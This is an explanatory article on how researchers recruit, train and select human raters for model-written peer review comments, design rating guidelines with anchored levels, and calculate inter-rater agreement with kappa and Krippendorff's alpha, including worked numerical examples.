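On the real task, the eight screened workers reached an alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 for a separate group of 276 unscreened workers. In the earlier endurance test, the screened workers agreed with one another more than three researchers in the field did.

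It is unclear whether the screened workers' ratings were correct. On 50 sampled questions, their scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.03, with a confidence interval from -0.61 to 0.65, which is too wide to support any conclusion. GPT-4's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.83, so the experts' scores were not simply erratic. Zhang and colleagues concede that their screening doesn't guarantee correct ratings. It selected people who could follow instructions and persist with the task, and such people may well share a misunderstanding.

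More recent studies often ask for a modest credential and add training or checks. In *RAVEL*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 36 people with a background in writing before they rated texts by models. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) hired 46 contractors with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject to grade 2,268 search results. Some batches contained a plainly off-topic document, and the researchers threw out a contractor's whole batch if the contractor graded that document above zero. Alpha was 0.571, which is higher than the median in *ReviewScore*. This doesn't show that graduates with a bachelor's degree make better raters than graduate students, because it's usually easier to say whether a document answers a query than whether a criticism of a paper is correct.

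### Dropping raters who disagree

Another way to select raters is to remove those who disagree with the rest. This always appears to work because it raises agreement. In the pruning example, the raters matched in four of the nine comparisons on helpfulness, or 44%. If the research group drops Rater 2, the remaining two raters match on two of the three comments, or 67%, although the group has learned nothing new about the comments. The average for Comment C also falls from 3 to 2.5, even though Rater 2 may have been the only one who understood it.

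Removing the rater who matches the others least often raises the average match rate among those who remain, because that rater's rate is below the average unless all the rates are equal. The increase would therefore happen even if all the raters had scored at random.

Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical filter to the 276 unscreened workers. It estimated each worker's competence from the ratings alone, and only workers above a threshold were kept. The loosest threshold kept 19% of the workers and gave an alpha of 0.380. The strictest kept 8% and gave an alpha of 0.754, well above the figure for the carefully screened workers. But at the strictest threshold, 12 of the 30 batches had no ratings left and there were only 1.2 workers per batch on average, so few workers remained who could disagree with each other.

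Disagreement is a good reason to look more closely at a rater, but a rater should be dropped only on other evidence. In the endurance test, one worker agreed poorly with the others, so the researchers checked the timing of that worker's clicks. The worker had scored most batches in less time than it takes to read the article. Removing this worker raised alpha from 0.396 to 0.454, and the increase is easier to defend here because the removal didn't rest on disagreement alone. Applying the same minimum time to every worker would be fairer still, since a worker who skips the reading may happen to agree with the rest.

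Schmidt and colleagues did allow raters to be excluded for low agreement, but a separate team made the decision, and it excluded one person. The study's main result was how often raters sided with a new measure of search quality when it disagreed with the standard one. Putting the excluded person's 14 batches back changed that figure from 72.4% to 72.3%. Any study that excludes raters can run this check, and a large change would be a warning that the result depends on the exclusions.

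Letting raters revise their scores can inflate agreement too. For *SummEval*, the experts re-examined scores that were more than two points apart in a second round, where they could see each other's scores. Their alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71. *HaRiM+* (2022) cites this improvement as a reason to trust the experts over the crowd, but the crowd workers had no second round. In *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), a study of product review summaries, three raters also discussed and re-rated every case where their scores differed by two points or more.

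Discussion can correct mistakes. If one rater points out that the appendix already has five seeds, the others will rightly lower their scores for Comment A. But people also give in to each other. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, could separate these effects because they used language models as raters on questions with known answers. Three models discussed each question for up to two rounds. Their accuracy improved, and their agreement became almost perfect. However, the group often failed to settle on the right answer even when one model had started with it. People may behave differently, but high agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of accuracy, and researchers should also report the level of agreement before it.

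Readers often can't tell what quality control a study used. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* cites a 2022 count in which only 7 of 71 papers with human ratings of summaries described any quality control.

### Outputs that take too long to check

Even well-matched raters cannot properly judge some outputs, because checking them takes longer than a study allows. Comment A implies that a gain of 0.3 points might be due to chance. A specialist can say within minutes whether that is plausible, but finding out whether it is true requires training the network several more times. Long proofs and large pieces of reproduced code also take too long to check. Raters then judge such outputs by how convincing they look, and may well agree with each other without knowing whether the outputs are correct.

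More time helps if the answer is somewhere in the paper. The students in *ReviewScore* spent 244 hours, or roughly eight and a half minutes per rating, and the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues worked at a similar pace. In that time a rater can find a passage in an appendix but can't repeat an experiment.

Ryu and colleagues also let the students search the web and read the authors' replies to reviewers, which often point to the page a reviewer overlooked. When the researchers gave an LLM judge the same replies, its agreement with the students rose from a kappa of 0.27 to 0.34 for reasoned criticisms but did not rise for questions. Some of the increase may come from the shared source rather than better judgement.

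A more promising approach is to break an output into parts and have software check what it can. For *ReviewScore*, a language model rewrote each reasoned criticism as premises and a conclusion, then translated them into formal logic. A program called a solver tested whether the conclusion followed from the premises, and if it didn't, the model tried again. The students then only had to judge whether each premise was true.

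Comment A would yield at least three premises: the paper reports one training run per result, the gain is 0.3 points, and different seeds can change the result by that much. Anyone can look up the first two, so experts can spend their time on the third, which needs a specialist or a new experiment.

The solver can't check whether a premise is true or whether the rewritten argument is what the reviewer meant. The students therefore rated how faithful each rewriting was, giving an average of 4.47 out of 5. Splitting the criticisms into premises also increased LLM judges' agreement with the students. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, kappa rose from 0.12 on whole criticisms to 0.40 on scores built up from the premises. Nobody has shown that splitting made the students more accurate.

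Raters should be able to say when a premise remains that no one can check in the time available. Without that option, they will probably pick a middle level, and the researchers won't be able to distinguish that rating from a considered 3.

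## How is a scale of four categories and five levels explained to raters?

Researchers explain a rating scale in a written guideline, which raters read before they start and consult as they work. The guideline defines each category and gives an anchor for each level, which is a description or example of what the level means. Without anchors, each rater has to decide what a 4 for actionability means. Sadallah and colleagues published the full guideline for RevUtil, with a description and a sample comment for each of the five levels in all four categories.

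### Choosing and defining the categories

A category should have its own score only if an item can score high on it and low on the others. Researchers can test this before recruiting raters by trying to write such an item. For example, "Table 3 is badly laid out" would score high on grounding because it points to an exact place in the paper, but low on verifiability because it gives no reason.

The test is harder to pass for some of the categories in *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark in which a language model rates review comments. Two of its five categories are actionability, defined as clear guidance that authors can implement, and solution, defined as proposing a path to improvement. A comment that does one will usually do the other. *PRISM* adds up the five scores, so such a comment gets credit twice for much the same thing.

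Scores in a dataset category also have to vary from item to item, because a score that is nearly always the same can't distinguish one comment from another. Sadallah and colleagues first had raters mark whether each comment was polite, but dropped the question because the vast majority of comments were. Checking politeness can still be useful in a tool that advises reviewers, even if it catches only the occasional rude comment. This may be why REVAS, the tool for ARR's reviewers, now checks tone. Its developers, UKP Lab and MBZUAI, list actionability, grounding, verifiability and tone as its quality checks, and no longer include helpfulness.

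Helpfulness is a deliberate exception to the rule of independence. The RevUtil guideline defines it as a summary of the other three categories, combined with the rater's own judgement. Researchers can therefore check whether those three leave out something raters care about. But averaging all four scores counts those three twice, because the helpfulness score already reflects them.

### Writing an anchor for every level

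For two of its categories, the RevUtil guideline builds the levels from two questions. For actionability, raters judge whether the comment states an action or only implies one, and whether the authors would know how to carry it out. The four combinations of answers become levels 2 to 5, and level 1 is for comments that give the authors nothing to do. Sadallah and colleagues gave more weight to the second question, because authors can often work out an implied action but can't do much with a vague one. An implied but concrete action therefore gets a 4, and a stated but vague one gets a 3.

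Grounding and specificity works the same way. Raters ask which part of the paper the comment addresses and what is wrong with that part, and the first question counts for more. The other two categories have no such questions, and their levels differ by degree. In shortened form, the anchors are:

| Level | Actionability | Grounding and specificity | Verifiability | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
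| 1 | Nothing the authors could act on | No identifiable part of the paper | A claim with no support | No real weakness or suggestion |
| 2 | Implied action, unclear how to do it | Authors can only guess the part; problem unclear | Some support, but vague or insufficient | A weakness with minimal guidance |
| 3 | Stated action, unclear how to do it | Authors can only guess the part; problem clear | Partial support with key elements missing | Some insight, but incomplete |
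| 4 | Implied action, clear how to do it | Part clear; problem unclear | Sufficient support with minor gaps | Clear and actionable, but could go further |
| 5 | Stated action, clear how to do it | Part and problem both clear | Thorough support | Detailed advice that allows significant improvements |

The first two columns are easier to apply because raters answer fairly concrete questions. For verifiability, raters must decide where "partial" support ends and "sufficient" support begins, and no wording fully settles that. For technical depth, which replaces helpfulness in *ProReviewer*, the level again depends on two things, whether a review engages with technical content such as methods or proofs and whether it explains why a problem matters. A review that does only the first gets a 4, and one that does only the second gets a 3.

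Sample comments help raters choose a level when the descriptions are not clear enough. The three raters in the pruning example gave actionability scores of 2, 4 and 3 to comment C, "It is unclear whether the method would still work on larger networks." The guideline's sample for level 2 is "It is not clear if this trend holds across different model architectures." If the raters had seen that sample, all three would probably have chosen 2.

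However, the sample for level 5 is a question: "What will happen if you use the evaluation metric X instead of Y?" If the reviewer had written "What happens on larger networks?", a rater could justify a 5 by analogy, even though the authors would run the same experiment in response. In a similar case from RevUtil, a comment asked how a method would cope with focusing distances that were not in its training data. Its human rating for actionability was 5, while GPT-4o gave it a 2.

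Borderline cases like this need an example on each side of the boundary, with a sentence explaining why they differ. When Sadallah and colleagues had GPT-4o rate comments, they included five examples per level in its instructions, each with a written reason for the score, and found that the reasons improved its ratings. Written reasons would probably help human raters too.

*Is Peer Review Really in Decline?* (Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) uses another good technique to illustrate how fully a review covers a paper. Its example for level 5 is a complete review, and its examples for the lower levels are the same review with more and more cut. Since the paper and the reviewer's style stay the same, raters can see exactly which omissions lower a review's level.

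### Rating one comment on all four categories

Suppose the model had returned a fourth comment on the pruning paper. Comment D reads: "The comparison with earlier pruning methods in Table 3 is unfair and should be made fairer." Under the RevUtil guideline, its scores would be:

- Actionability: 3. The comment states an action, but the authors would not know how to carry it out.
- Grounding and specificity: 4. The authors know exactly where to look, but not what is unfair.
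- Verifiability: 1. "Unfair" is a claim, and the comment gives no reason for it.
- Helpfulness: 2. The comment identifies a possible weakness with almost no guidance.

Two more sentences would change all four scores: "The new method had 200 passes through the training data and the older methods had 100. Longer training alone can raise accuracy, so retrain the older methods with 200." Actionability, grounding and helpfulness would rise to 5. Verifiability should too, because a sound common-sense argument counts as full support under the guideline, but a rater who expects a citation might give it a 4.

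### When a category does not apply

For verifiability, the RevUtil guideline adds a sixth option, X, for comments that make no claim, such as "What do the colors in Figure 1 mean?" Raters judge verifiability by how well the reviewer supports a claim, so they can't place these comments on the five levels.

Raters found it very hard to agree on when to use X, the label for comments that make no claim. The guideline counts a request for changes as a claim, but not a request for clarification. It counts a remark that something is missing only if the remark suggests a change, but nearly every such remark in a list of weaknesses does. The guideline's own example of X is "This algorithm is slow, as it relies on an O(N²) algorithm." A rater could reasonably read that as a claim (the algorithm is slow) with a good reason attached, and give it a 5.

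Sadallah and colleagues measured agreement on this choice with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well two raters pick out the same comments. F1 averaged 0.189 across the three pairs of raters. Two raters scored 0.404 with each other, but each scored below 0.09 with the third, who evidently had a different idea of what a claim is.

Researchers also have to decide how "not applicable" ratings affect the results. Sadallah and colleagues excluded comments marked X when they calculated agreement on the levels. *ProReviewer* counts a missing claim as 0, the bottom of its final scale. *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* (2021) scores justification as the share of a review's criticisms that come with evidence. It gives a review with no criticisms a 1, the best possible score.

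Leaving such items out of the average and reporting their number is safer than either extreme. When raters don't have time to check a claim, it should not go under the same option, because it does need support.

### How far the RevUtil raters agreed

Sadallah and colleagues recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. The raters had to be native English speakers who had a doctorate in computer science or information technology or were studying for one. They did not need to have published anything, so some may not have met ARR's conditions for reviewers. They received $12 an hour.

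The researchers tried out 48 people in three preliminary studies and kept the two whose ratings best matched a set that the first two authors had agreed on. The main author was the third rater. For the 1,430 comments, their agreement was as follows (weighted kappa is a version of kappa that treats large differences as more serious than small ones):

| Category | Weighted kappa | Alpha | Comments with three different ratings |
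|---|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 0.614 | 0.561 | 222 |
| Grounding and specificity | 0.435 | 0.391 | 187 |
| Verifiability | 0.495 | 0.458 | 407 |
| Helpfulness | 0.511 | 0.469 | 319 |

On both measures, raters agreed more on helpfulness, the openly subjective category, than on grounding, which looks like a matter of fact. Sadallah and colleagues traced many of the disputes over grounding to comments that refer to part of a paper without naming it, such as "The method is only tested on two datasets." Raters disagreed about whether the paper's authors would know which part was meant. Even where all three raters chose different levels for grounding, about three-quarters of the differences between pairs of raters were only one or two levels.

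These figures probably overstate how consistently raters can apply the guideline. The two hired raters were the best of 48 at matching the authors' ratings, and the third rater was an author. Two ordinary doctoral students given the same instructions would presumably agree less.

### Using the scale on model-written reviews

Sadallah and colleagues also tried their scale on reviews by GPT-4, now a very old model. The first author rated 95 comments from human reviews and 47 from GPT-4's reviews of the same 20 papers. The human comments did better overall, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

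*ProReviewer*, a system that writes reviews, had a larger test. The LLM judges scored its reviews and those of rival systems from 1 to 5. The five human raters, who had reviewed for leading AI conferences, instead saw two anonymous reviews of the same paper and chose the better one in each category, or called it a tie. Their instructions included all five levels for each category, so that they would share an idea of what "better" meant. The instructions also asked them to judge each category separately, ignore length and not guess which system had written a review.

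On a sample of 50 papers, the reviewers preferred *ProReviewer* to every rival on actionability, grounding and technical depth. They preferred it to all but one rival on verifiability, and that rival beat it narrowly. Alpha was 0.44 for actionability, 0.70 for grounding, 0.56 for technical depth and 0.55 for verifiability.

Raters agreed most on actionability and least on grounding in RevUtil, while the reverse was true in *ProReviewer*, probably because the raters had different tasks. People can usually tell which of two whole reviews refers to more sections and tables, even if they would disagree about whether a single vague comment is a 3 or a 4. Researchers therefore can't assume that raters will agree on a category just because raters in another study agreed on one with the same name.

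### Common faults and their remedies

Psychologists call it a halo effect when a rater's overall impression of an item influences its scores in every category, as may have happened with the crowd workers in *SummEval*. Sadallah and colleagues printed seven sample comments with their human ratings, and no comment's scores differ by more than one level. One comment lists a typo, an undefined symbol and some unexplained colors in a figure. It received a 5 for helpfulness, although the anchor for that level requires significant improvements to the paper. The raters may have been swayed by how clear and specific the list is. Seven samples are too few to prove a halo effect, and some comments are good in every respect.

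The usual remedy is to have raters score every comment on one category before they start the next. This takes longer because they read each comment four times. Sadallah and colleagues used this approach with GPT-4o, asking for each category in a separate request. Researchers can also check for a halo by planting a few items like Comment D, whose scores should range from 1 to 4 across the categories. A rater who gives such an item a 2 or a 3 in every category is probably not separating the categories.

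Some raters avoid the ends of a scale because a 1 seems harsh and a 5 seems to mean perfection. Anchors can reduce this tendency if real items can reach the top and bottom levels and the guideline includes examples of items that did. In RevUtil, most of the scores on which at least two people agreed were 1s and 5s, so the raters were willing to use the ends, whereas GPT-4o chose 3 most often.

The opposite fault occurs when nearly all scores fall at one end of the scale. *RBTACT* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that write review comments, and had three experienced reviewers rate comments from nine systems on five levels. The average scores for relevance ranged from 4.58 to 4.98, so less than half a level separated the best system from the worst. Researchers would normally notice this in a small pilot, and could then make level 5 harder to reach or drop the category.

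Anchors that mix two qualities also make the steps between levels unequal, which is a less obvious problem. On actionability, raters who choose 3 and 4 disagree about both underlying questions, while raters who choose 2 and 4 disagree about only one. An average or a weighted kappa still treats the gap between 2 and 4 as the larger disagreement.

Researchers can avoid this by asking the two questions separately and having a program work out the level. With Comment C, they would see that Raters 1 and 2 agreed that the action was implied and differed only on whether the authors would know how to carry it out. Wu and colleagues split grounding and specificity into two categories. All nine systems scored higher on grounding than on specificity, which a combined score would have hidden. Where the steps remain unequal, researchers should report how many items received each level as well as the average.

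Even with good anchors, raters can have different private standards. In RevUtil, two raters scored the comment "The architecture used for the experiments is not clearly explained" high for actionability, and the third scored it low. They disagreed about how much detail a comment needs before authors can act on it. A rule that naming the missing information is enough, for example, would settle such cases. Calculating agreement for each pair of raters also helps, since this revealed the rater who understood claims differently.

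The levels can also be defined by how authors responded to a comment instead of by how the comment reads. Wu and colleagues sorted authors' replies to review comments into five groups: the authors had revised the paper, given a specific plan to revise it, made a vague promise, defended the paper without changing it, or deflected the criticism. People who labeled replies this way agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79. This definition is closer to what actionability is supposed to mean, which is that authors can act on the comment. But authors sometimes promise changes just to get a paper accepted, and they may refuse a clear request because they think it is wrong.

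### Fewer levels, or a choice between two items

A scale with fewer levels gives raters fewer distinctions to learn. *PRISM* uses three levels, from 0 to 2. *Can We Automate Scientific Reviewing?* also uses three for the accuracy of a review's summary: incorrect or absent, partially correct, and correct. Sadallah and colleagues first tried yes-or-no labels but found them too crude for their purpose.

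Merging levels can only raise raw agreement or leave it unchanged. If the research group in the pruning example merges levels 1 and 2 into "low" and levels 4 and 5 into "high", the matches on helpfulness rise from four of nine to six, although nobody has changed their mind. Two people who pick levels at random also match more often, 33% of the time with three levels compared with 20% with five. To find out whether three levels work better, researchers would have to ask similar raters to rate the same comments on both scales and correct for chance agreement.

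The choice also depends on how the researchers will use the ratings. Three levels are enough to filter out useless comments, but they may not show whether a new version of a model gives slightly more practical advice than the old one.

Asking raters to choose between two items avoids several of the problems above. A strict rater and a lenient rater can give two reviews different levels and still prefer the same one. Raters don't have to decide whether something is a 3 or a 4, and they can't keep choosing the middle of the scale, though they could still call everything a tie.

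The main drawback of comparing pairs is that a choice does not show how good either item is. A review that wins 90% of its comparisons may still be useless if the others are worse. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 10 with five systems to 36 with nine. To limit the work in the first round of human ratings, *ProReviewer* used only five of the ten possible pairs for each paper, rotating them so that every pair was used for some papers.

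Assigning levels and choosing between pairs can also produce different rankings. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5-chat, one of the nine systems tested, rate actionability both ways on 105 papers. DeepReviewer-14B ranked third when GPT-5-chat assigned levels and fifth when it chose between pairs, while DeepSeek-V3.2 moved from sixth to third.

Many of the gaps were small enough to be noise. The researchers' own system beat GPT-5-chat by 0.10 levels in the ratings and won 60 of 105 comparisons (57%). If the two systems were equally good, chance would still produce at least 60 wins about one time in twelve, so the second result is less decisive than it sounds. Studies should collect both levels and choices where resources allow, at least for a sample of items.

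### Training the raters

Raters seldom read a guideline as its writers intended, so researchers normally test it before the main study. They start with a pilot, in which they rate some items themselves and fix the obvious gaps. The recruited raters then score trial items independently, because discussing them first would hide the misunderstandings the trial is meant to reveal. Everyone then discusses the items on which the scores differed, and the researchers revise the guideline's wording. Finally, the raters score a second trial set, which should contain new items so that they can't rely on remembering what the group decided.

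The group can settle the dispute over Comment C, for example, by adding a rule that raters should either consider only what the comment says or assume an experienced author. Either rule would improve agreement, but the resulting scores would measure different things, since a beginner may not know which experiment to run.

RevUtil's preliminary studies served more to select raters than to train them. Candidates completed an online form with the definitions and questions to test their understanding, and the researchers then compared the candidates' ratings with the authors'. Selection is quicker than training, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary reader can follow the guideline. In the main study, raters worked in batches of 100 to 200 comments to avoid fatigue, since even a well-trained rater can become careless after several hours.

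### A guideline that failed and its replacement

Kuznetsov and colleagues needed human ratings to check an automatic measure of review quality. They began with 100 reviews from RottenReviews, a dataset by Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) in which people had rated reviews on twelve qualities and overall. Ebrahimi and colleagues had not reported how far their raters agreed, so Kuznetsov and colleagues had two experts in language technology rate 30 of the reviews again with the original guideline.

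The raters agreed poorly. Alpha was no higher than 0.267 for any of the twelve qualities, and for six of them it was negative, meaning agreement was worse than chance. Fairness was lowest, at -0.321. The paper reports an average of 0.18, but the twelve published values average 0.00. They average 0.18 only if the minus signs are dropped. Agreement on overall quality was much higher, at 0.461, so the raters had a fairly similar sense of which reviews were good but could not agree on the reasons.

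Two of the researchers then wrote a new guideline with six categories. They refined it by rating the same 30 reviews and discussing the unclear cases. A third rater, a doctoral student, received training, rated three reviews as a trial and then rated the 30. The figures for alpha compare like this:

| Category | Old guideline | New guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | 0.248 | 0.531 |
| Comprehensiveness (old) or substantiveness (new) | 0.179 | 0.615 |
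| Grounding | not a category | 0.493 |

The three new figures average 0.55. For the other new categories (stance, objectivity and readability), more than 90% of the ratings fell on one level. Alpha can mislead in that situation, so the researchers used a different measure. It averaged 0.97 and can't be compared with the old figures.

The clearer wording probably helped raters agree. For actionability, the new guideline uses RevUtil's levels and sample comments, which gave raters concrete anchors. But the researchers also changed what they asked raters to judge. Substantiveness mostly depends on how many of four topics a review discusses (contributions, methodology, evaluation and presentation), and raters are told not to worry about whether the discussion is specific. This is close to counting, which people do more consistently than judging. The guideline describes objectivity as very hard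 to judge, and raters are told to give a low score only if a review is obviously one-sided. The researchers also dropped factuality and fairness as categories.

The scoring method for actionability may also have raised agreement. Raters score each comment in the review's weaknesses and questions, average the scores and round up. Averaging cancels out some disagreements over single comments. With rounding up, a review gets a 1 only if every comment is a 1, and any average above 4 becomes a 5.

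The raters had also practiced a lot on these reviews. Two of them wrote the guideline while discussing the same 30 reviews later used to measure agreement. The third rater came to the reviews later, so that person's agreement with the other two would be better evidence that the wording works for someone new, but the published figures combine all three. Only one rater scored each of the remaining 70 reviews, so those scores can't show whether the agreement would hold on new reviews.

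The improvement in actionability is therefore real for these raters and reviews, but nobody knows how much of it came from the wording. To find out, researchers could recruit new raters, give half the old definition of actionability and half the new one, and have both groups score the same unfamiliar reviews comment by comment.

If experts can't agree on whether a review is fair, asking which topics it covers may produce more useful data. But the resulting scores don't measure fairness, so a review that covers all four topics and treats the authors unfairly can still score well.

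## How is agreement calculated?

Most agreement measures compare how much the raters differed with how much they would have differed if their ratings were unrelated to the items. The measures vary in how heavily they weight a given difference and in how they estimate the disagreement expected by chance. On the invented data below, these two choices alone move the result from 0.45 to 0.79.

Suppose two raters, A and B, score 20 review comments for actionability on the five-level scale. The table counts the comments that received each combination of levels:

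| | B chose 2 | B chose 3 | B chose 4 | B chose 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chose 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A chose 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A chose 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| A chose 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 20 |

Neither rater used level 1. They agreed on the 12 comments along the diagonal (2 + 3 + 4 + 3) and differed by one level on the other eight.

### Percent agreement and chance

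Percent agreement is the number of matches divided by the number of items, here 12 / 20 = 60%.

Some of those matches are luck. Rater A gave a 4 to 35% of the comments, and so did Rater B. If their ratings were unrelated to the comments, both would still choose 4 for 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, of them. Adding up the same product for every level gives the expected agreement:

0.15² + 0.30² + 0.35² + 0.20² = 0.275

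Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the raters covered:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

kappa = (0.60 − 0.275) / (1 − 0.275) = 0.45

Like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Statisticians call such figures chance-corrected coefficients.

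James describes an older coefficient, S, which estimates chance agreement by assuming that raters use all levels equally often. With five levels, chance agreement is 20% and S is 0.50. But if the scale had a sixth level that nobody used, S would rise to 0.52 for the same ratings, which makes little sense. Cohen's kappa avoids this by estimating chance agreement from the levels the raters actually chose, although it has problems when nearly all ratings fall on one level.

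### Giving credit for near misses

Cohen's kappa treats 4 against 5 as just as bad as 1 against 5. Cohen's later version, weighted kappa (1968), gives each disagreement a penalty that depends on its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average expected penalty)

With linear weights, the penalty is the number of levels between the two ratings. With quadratic weights, it is the square of that number, so a gap of two levels is penalized four times as much as a gap of one. Many texts divide the penalties by the largest possible penalty, which doesn't change the result because the divisor cancels out.

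To find the expected penalty, pair each of A's 20 ratings with each of B's 20 ratings. Of the 400 pairs, 110 match, 176 are one level apart, 90 are two apart and 24 are three apart. The expected penalties are:

- Unweighted: (176 + 90 + 24) / 400 = 0.725
- Linear: (176 + 2 × 90 + 3 × 24) / 400 = 1.07
- Quadratic: (176 + 4 × 90 + 9 × 24) / 400 = 1.88

The observed penalty is 8 / 20 = 0.40 in all three cases, because every real disagreement is one level wide and one squared is still one. This gives:

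| Version of kappa | Observed penalty | Expected penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 0.40 | 0.725 | 0.45 |
| Linear | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic | 0.40 | 1.88 | 0.79 |

The difference comes entirely from the expected penalty. Raters who chose at random would often be two or three levels apart, and steeper weights penalize those gaps more heavily. The penalty for the real raters' one-level gaps therefore becomes smaller relative to the expected penalty.

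*Cohen's quadratically weighted kappa is higher than linearly weighted kappa* (Warrens, 2012) proves that the order in its title always holds when raters disagree on some items but never by more than one level. Real ratings often come close to that pattern. *Weighted kappa is higher than Cohen's kappa for tridiagonal agreement tables* (Warrens, 2011) gives the example of two trained readers who graded eye color in 324 photographs on five levels. They disagreed on 51 photographs, but by more than one level on only two. Kappa was 0.80 without weights, 0.91 with linear weights and 0.97 with quadratic weights.

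Large disagreements lower weighted kappa. Suppose Rater B had given a 5 to the one comment that A rated 2 and B rated 3. Percent agreement would still be 60% and unweighted kappa 0.45, but linear kappa would fall from 0.63 to 0.54 and quadratic kappa from 0.79 to 0.59.

With very few items, one large disagreement can determine the result. *TripleGrader* (Lamichhane and Yue, 2026) shows this with invented scores from three raters for four items, on a scale from 0 to 10. The raters agree closely on three items, but their scores for the remaining item range from 3 to 10. The quadratic kappa for multiple raters is -0.32, which means agreement is worse than chance.

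Neither set of weights is correct in general. Linear weights are easier to explain, because a five-level rating amounts to four yes-or-no answers about whether the comment is above level 1, above level 2, and so on. The linear penalty is the number of those answers on which the raters differ. Quadratic weights suit cases where one large error does more harm than several small ones. They are also closely related to the intraclass correlation, explained below.

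Researchers should choose the weights before they see the ratings and should always name them, because a "weighted kappa of 0.7" could describe quite different sets of ratings. Warrens (2013), in *Weighted Kappas for Tables*, analyzes three-level scales and concludes that different versions of weighted kappa cannot share one set of guidelines for what counts as high, which is a problem for labels such as "substantial".

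### The same pattern in real ratings

Duan and Li (2026), in *TADDLE*, present a system that detects flawed model-written reviews. To check their human ratings, two people independently rated the overall quality of 90 such reviews on five levels. The results look a lot like the invented ones:

| | Invented example | TADDLE |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 20 | 90 |
| Same level | 60% | 57.8% |
| One level apart | 40% | 38.9% |
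| Two levels apart | 0% | 3.3% |
| Linear kappa | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Quadratic kappa | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The published figures imply expected penalties of about 1.0 (linear) and 1.9 (quadratic), nearly the same as in the example. So most of the difference in quadratic kappa comes from the three reviews on which the raters were two levels apart, which account for 12 of the 47 penalty points. If those gaps had been one level wide, quadratic kappa would have been about 0.78.

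Duan and Li also report that 96.7% of the pairs of ratings were within one level of each other. This figure isn't corrected for chance, which makes agreement look stronger than it is. In the invented example, random pairs would be within one level 71.5% of the time, and the chance rate for TADDLE is probably similar.

A study that uses a pass mark should report agreement on the pass or fail verdicts as well as on the scores, because linear and quadratic weights count every one-point disagreement equally. Duan and Li count a review as deficient if its score is below 4, so a disagreement between 3 and 4 changes the verdict, but one between 4 and 5 does not. The two raters gave different scores to 38 reviews and reached different verdicts on 14 of them. Kappa for the verdicts was 0.64.

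### Krippendorff's alpha

Alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, also starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha differs from kappa in how it estimates chance. Kappa pairs A's ratings with B's, while alpha pools all the ratings, regardless of who gave them, and calculates how much two ratings drawn from the pool would differ on average. In the example, the pool has 40 ratings: six 2s, twelve 3s, fourteen 4s and eight 5s. There are 40 × 39 = 1,560 ways to draw one rating and then another, and the two differ in 1,160 of them.

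For labels without an order (nominal alpha), the expected disagreement is therefore 1,160 / 1,560 = 0.744, and alpha is 1 − 0.40 / 0.744 = 0.46. Cohen's kappa was 0.45, so James's statement that the two are mathematically equivalent in this case isn't quite right. They differ slightly because alpha never pairs a rating with itself, and this difference shrinks as the number of ratings grows. When two raters use the levels with different frequencies, alpha also differs from kappa because it pools their ratings.

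For ordered levels, Krippendorff's method measures distance by how many ratings lie between two levels. It counts half the ratings at each end and all the ratings in between, then squares the total:

- From 2 to 3: half of 6 plus half of 12 = 9, squared = 81
- From 3 to 4: half of 12 plus half of 14 = 13, squared = 169
- From 4 to 5: half of 14 plus half of 8 = 11, squared = 121
- From 2 to 5: half of 6, plus 12, plus 14, plus half of 8 = 33, squared = 1,089

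The distance from level 2 to level 4 is 22 before squaring, and the distance from 3 to 5 is 24. A step between two commonly used levels therefore counts as a larger disagreement than a step between two rarely used ones, on the reasoning that it moves an item past more of the other items.

The example has two disagreements between 2 and 3, four between 3 and 4, and two between 4 and 5. The average observed disagreement is (2 × 81 + 4 × 169 + 2 × 121) / 20 = 54. The average over all possible draws from the pool is 251.3. Ordinal alpha is 1 − 54 / 251.3 = 0.79.

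If researchers instead treat the levels as evenly spaced numbers, they use the plain squared difference. This version, interval alpha, is also 0.79 here, though the two versions differ in the third decimal and can differ by more in other data. *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021), which describes a program for the statistics language R, lists the plain squared difference as the distance for ordinal scales. Two programs can therefore give different "ordinal" alphas for the same ratings, so a study should name the program as well as the measure.

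### More than two raters

Fleiss' kappa (1971) extends the idea of unweighted kappa to any number of raters, as long as every item has the same number of ratings. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that chose the same level:

agreement on one item = matching pairs / all pairs of raters

The average over all items is the observed agreement. Expected agreement comes from the pooled ratings, and the last step is the same as for Cohen's kappa. (In James's version of the formula, the letter *N* stands for both the number of raters and the number of items, so it needs careful reading.)

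The three raters in the pruning example gave Comment A three 5s for actionability, Comment B three 1s, and Comment C a 2, a 4 and a 3. Agreement is 1 on the first two comments and 0 on Comment C, so it averages 0.667. The nine ratings are three 5s, three 1s and one each of 2, 3 and 4, so expected agreement is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 81 = 0.259. Fleiss' kappa is (0.667 − 0.259) / (1 − 0.259) = 0.55.

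For the 20 comments that A and B rated, Fleiss' kappa is 0.45, the same as Cohen's. The two are equal here because A used each level as often as B did.

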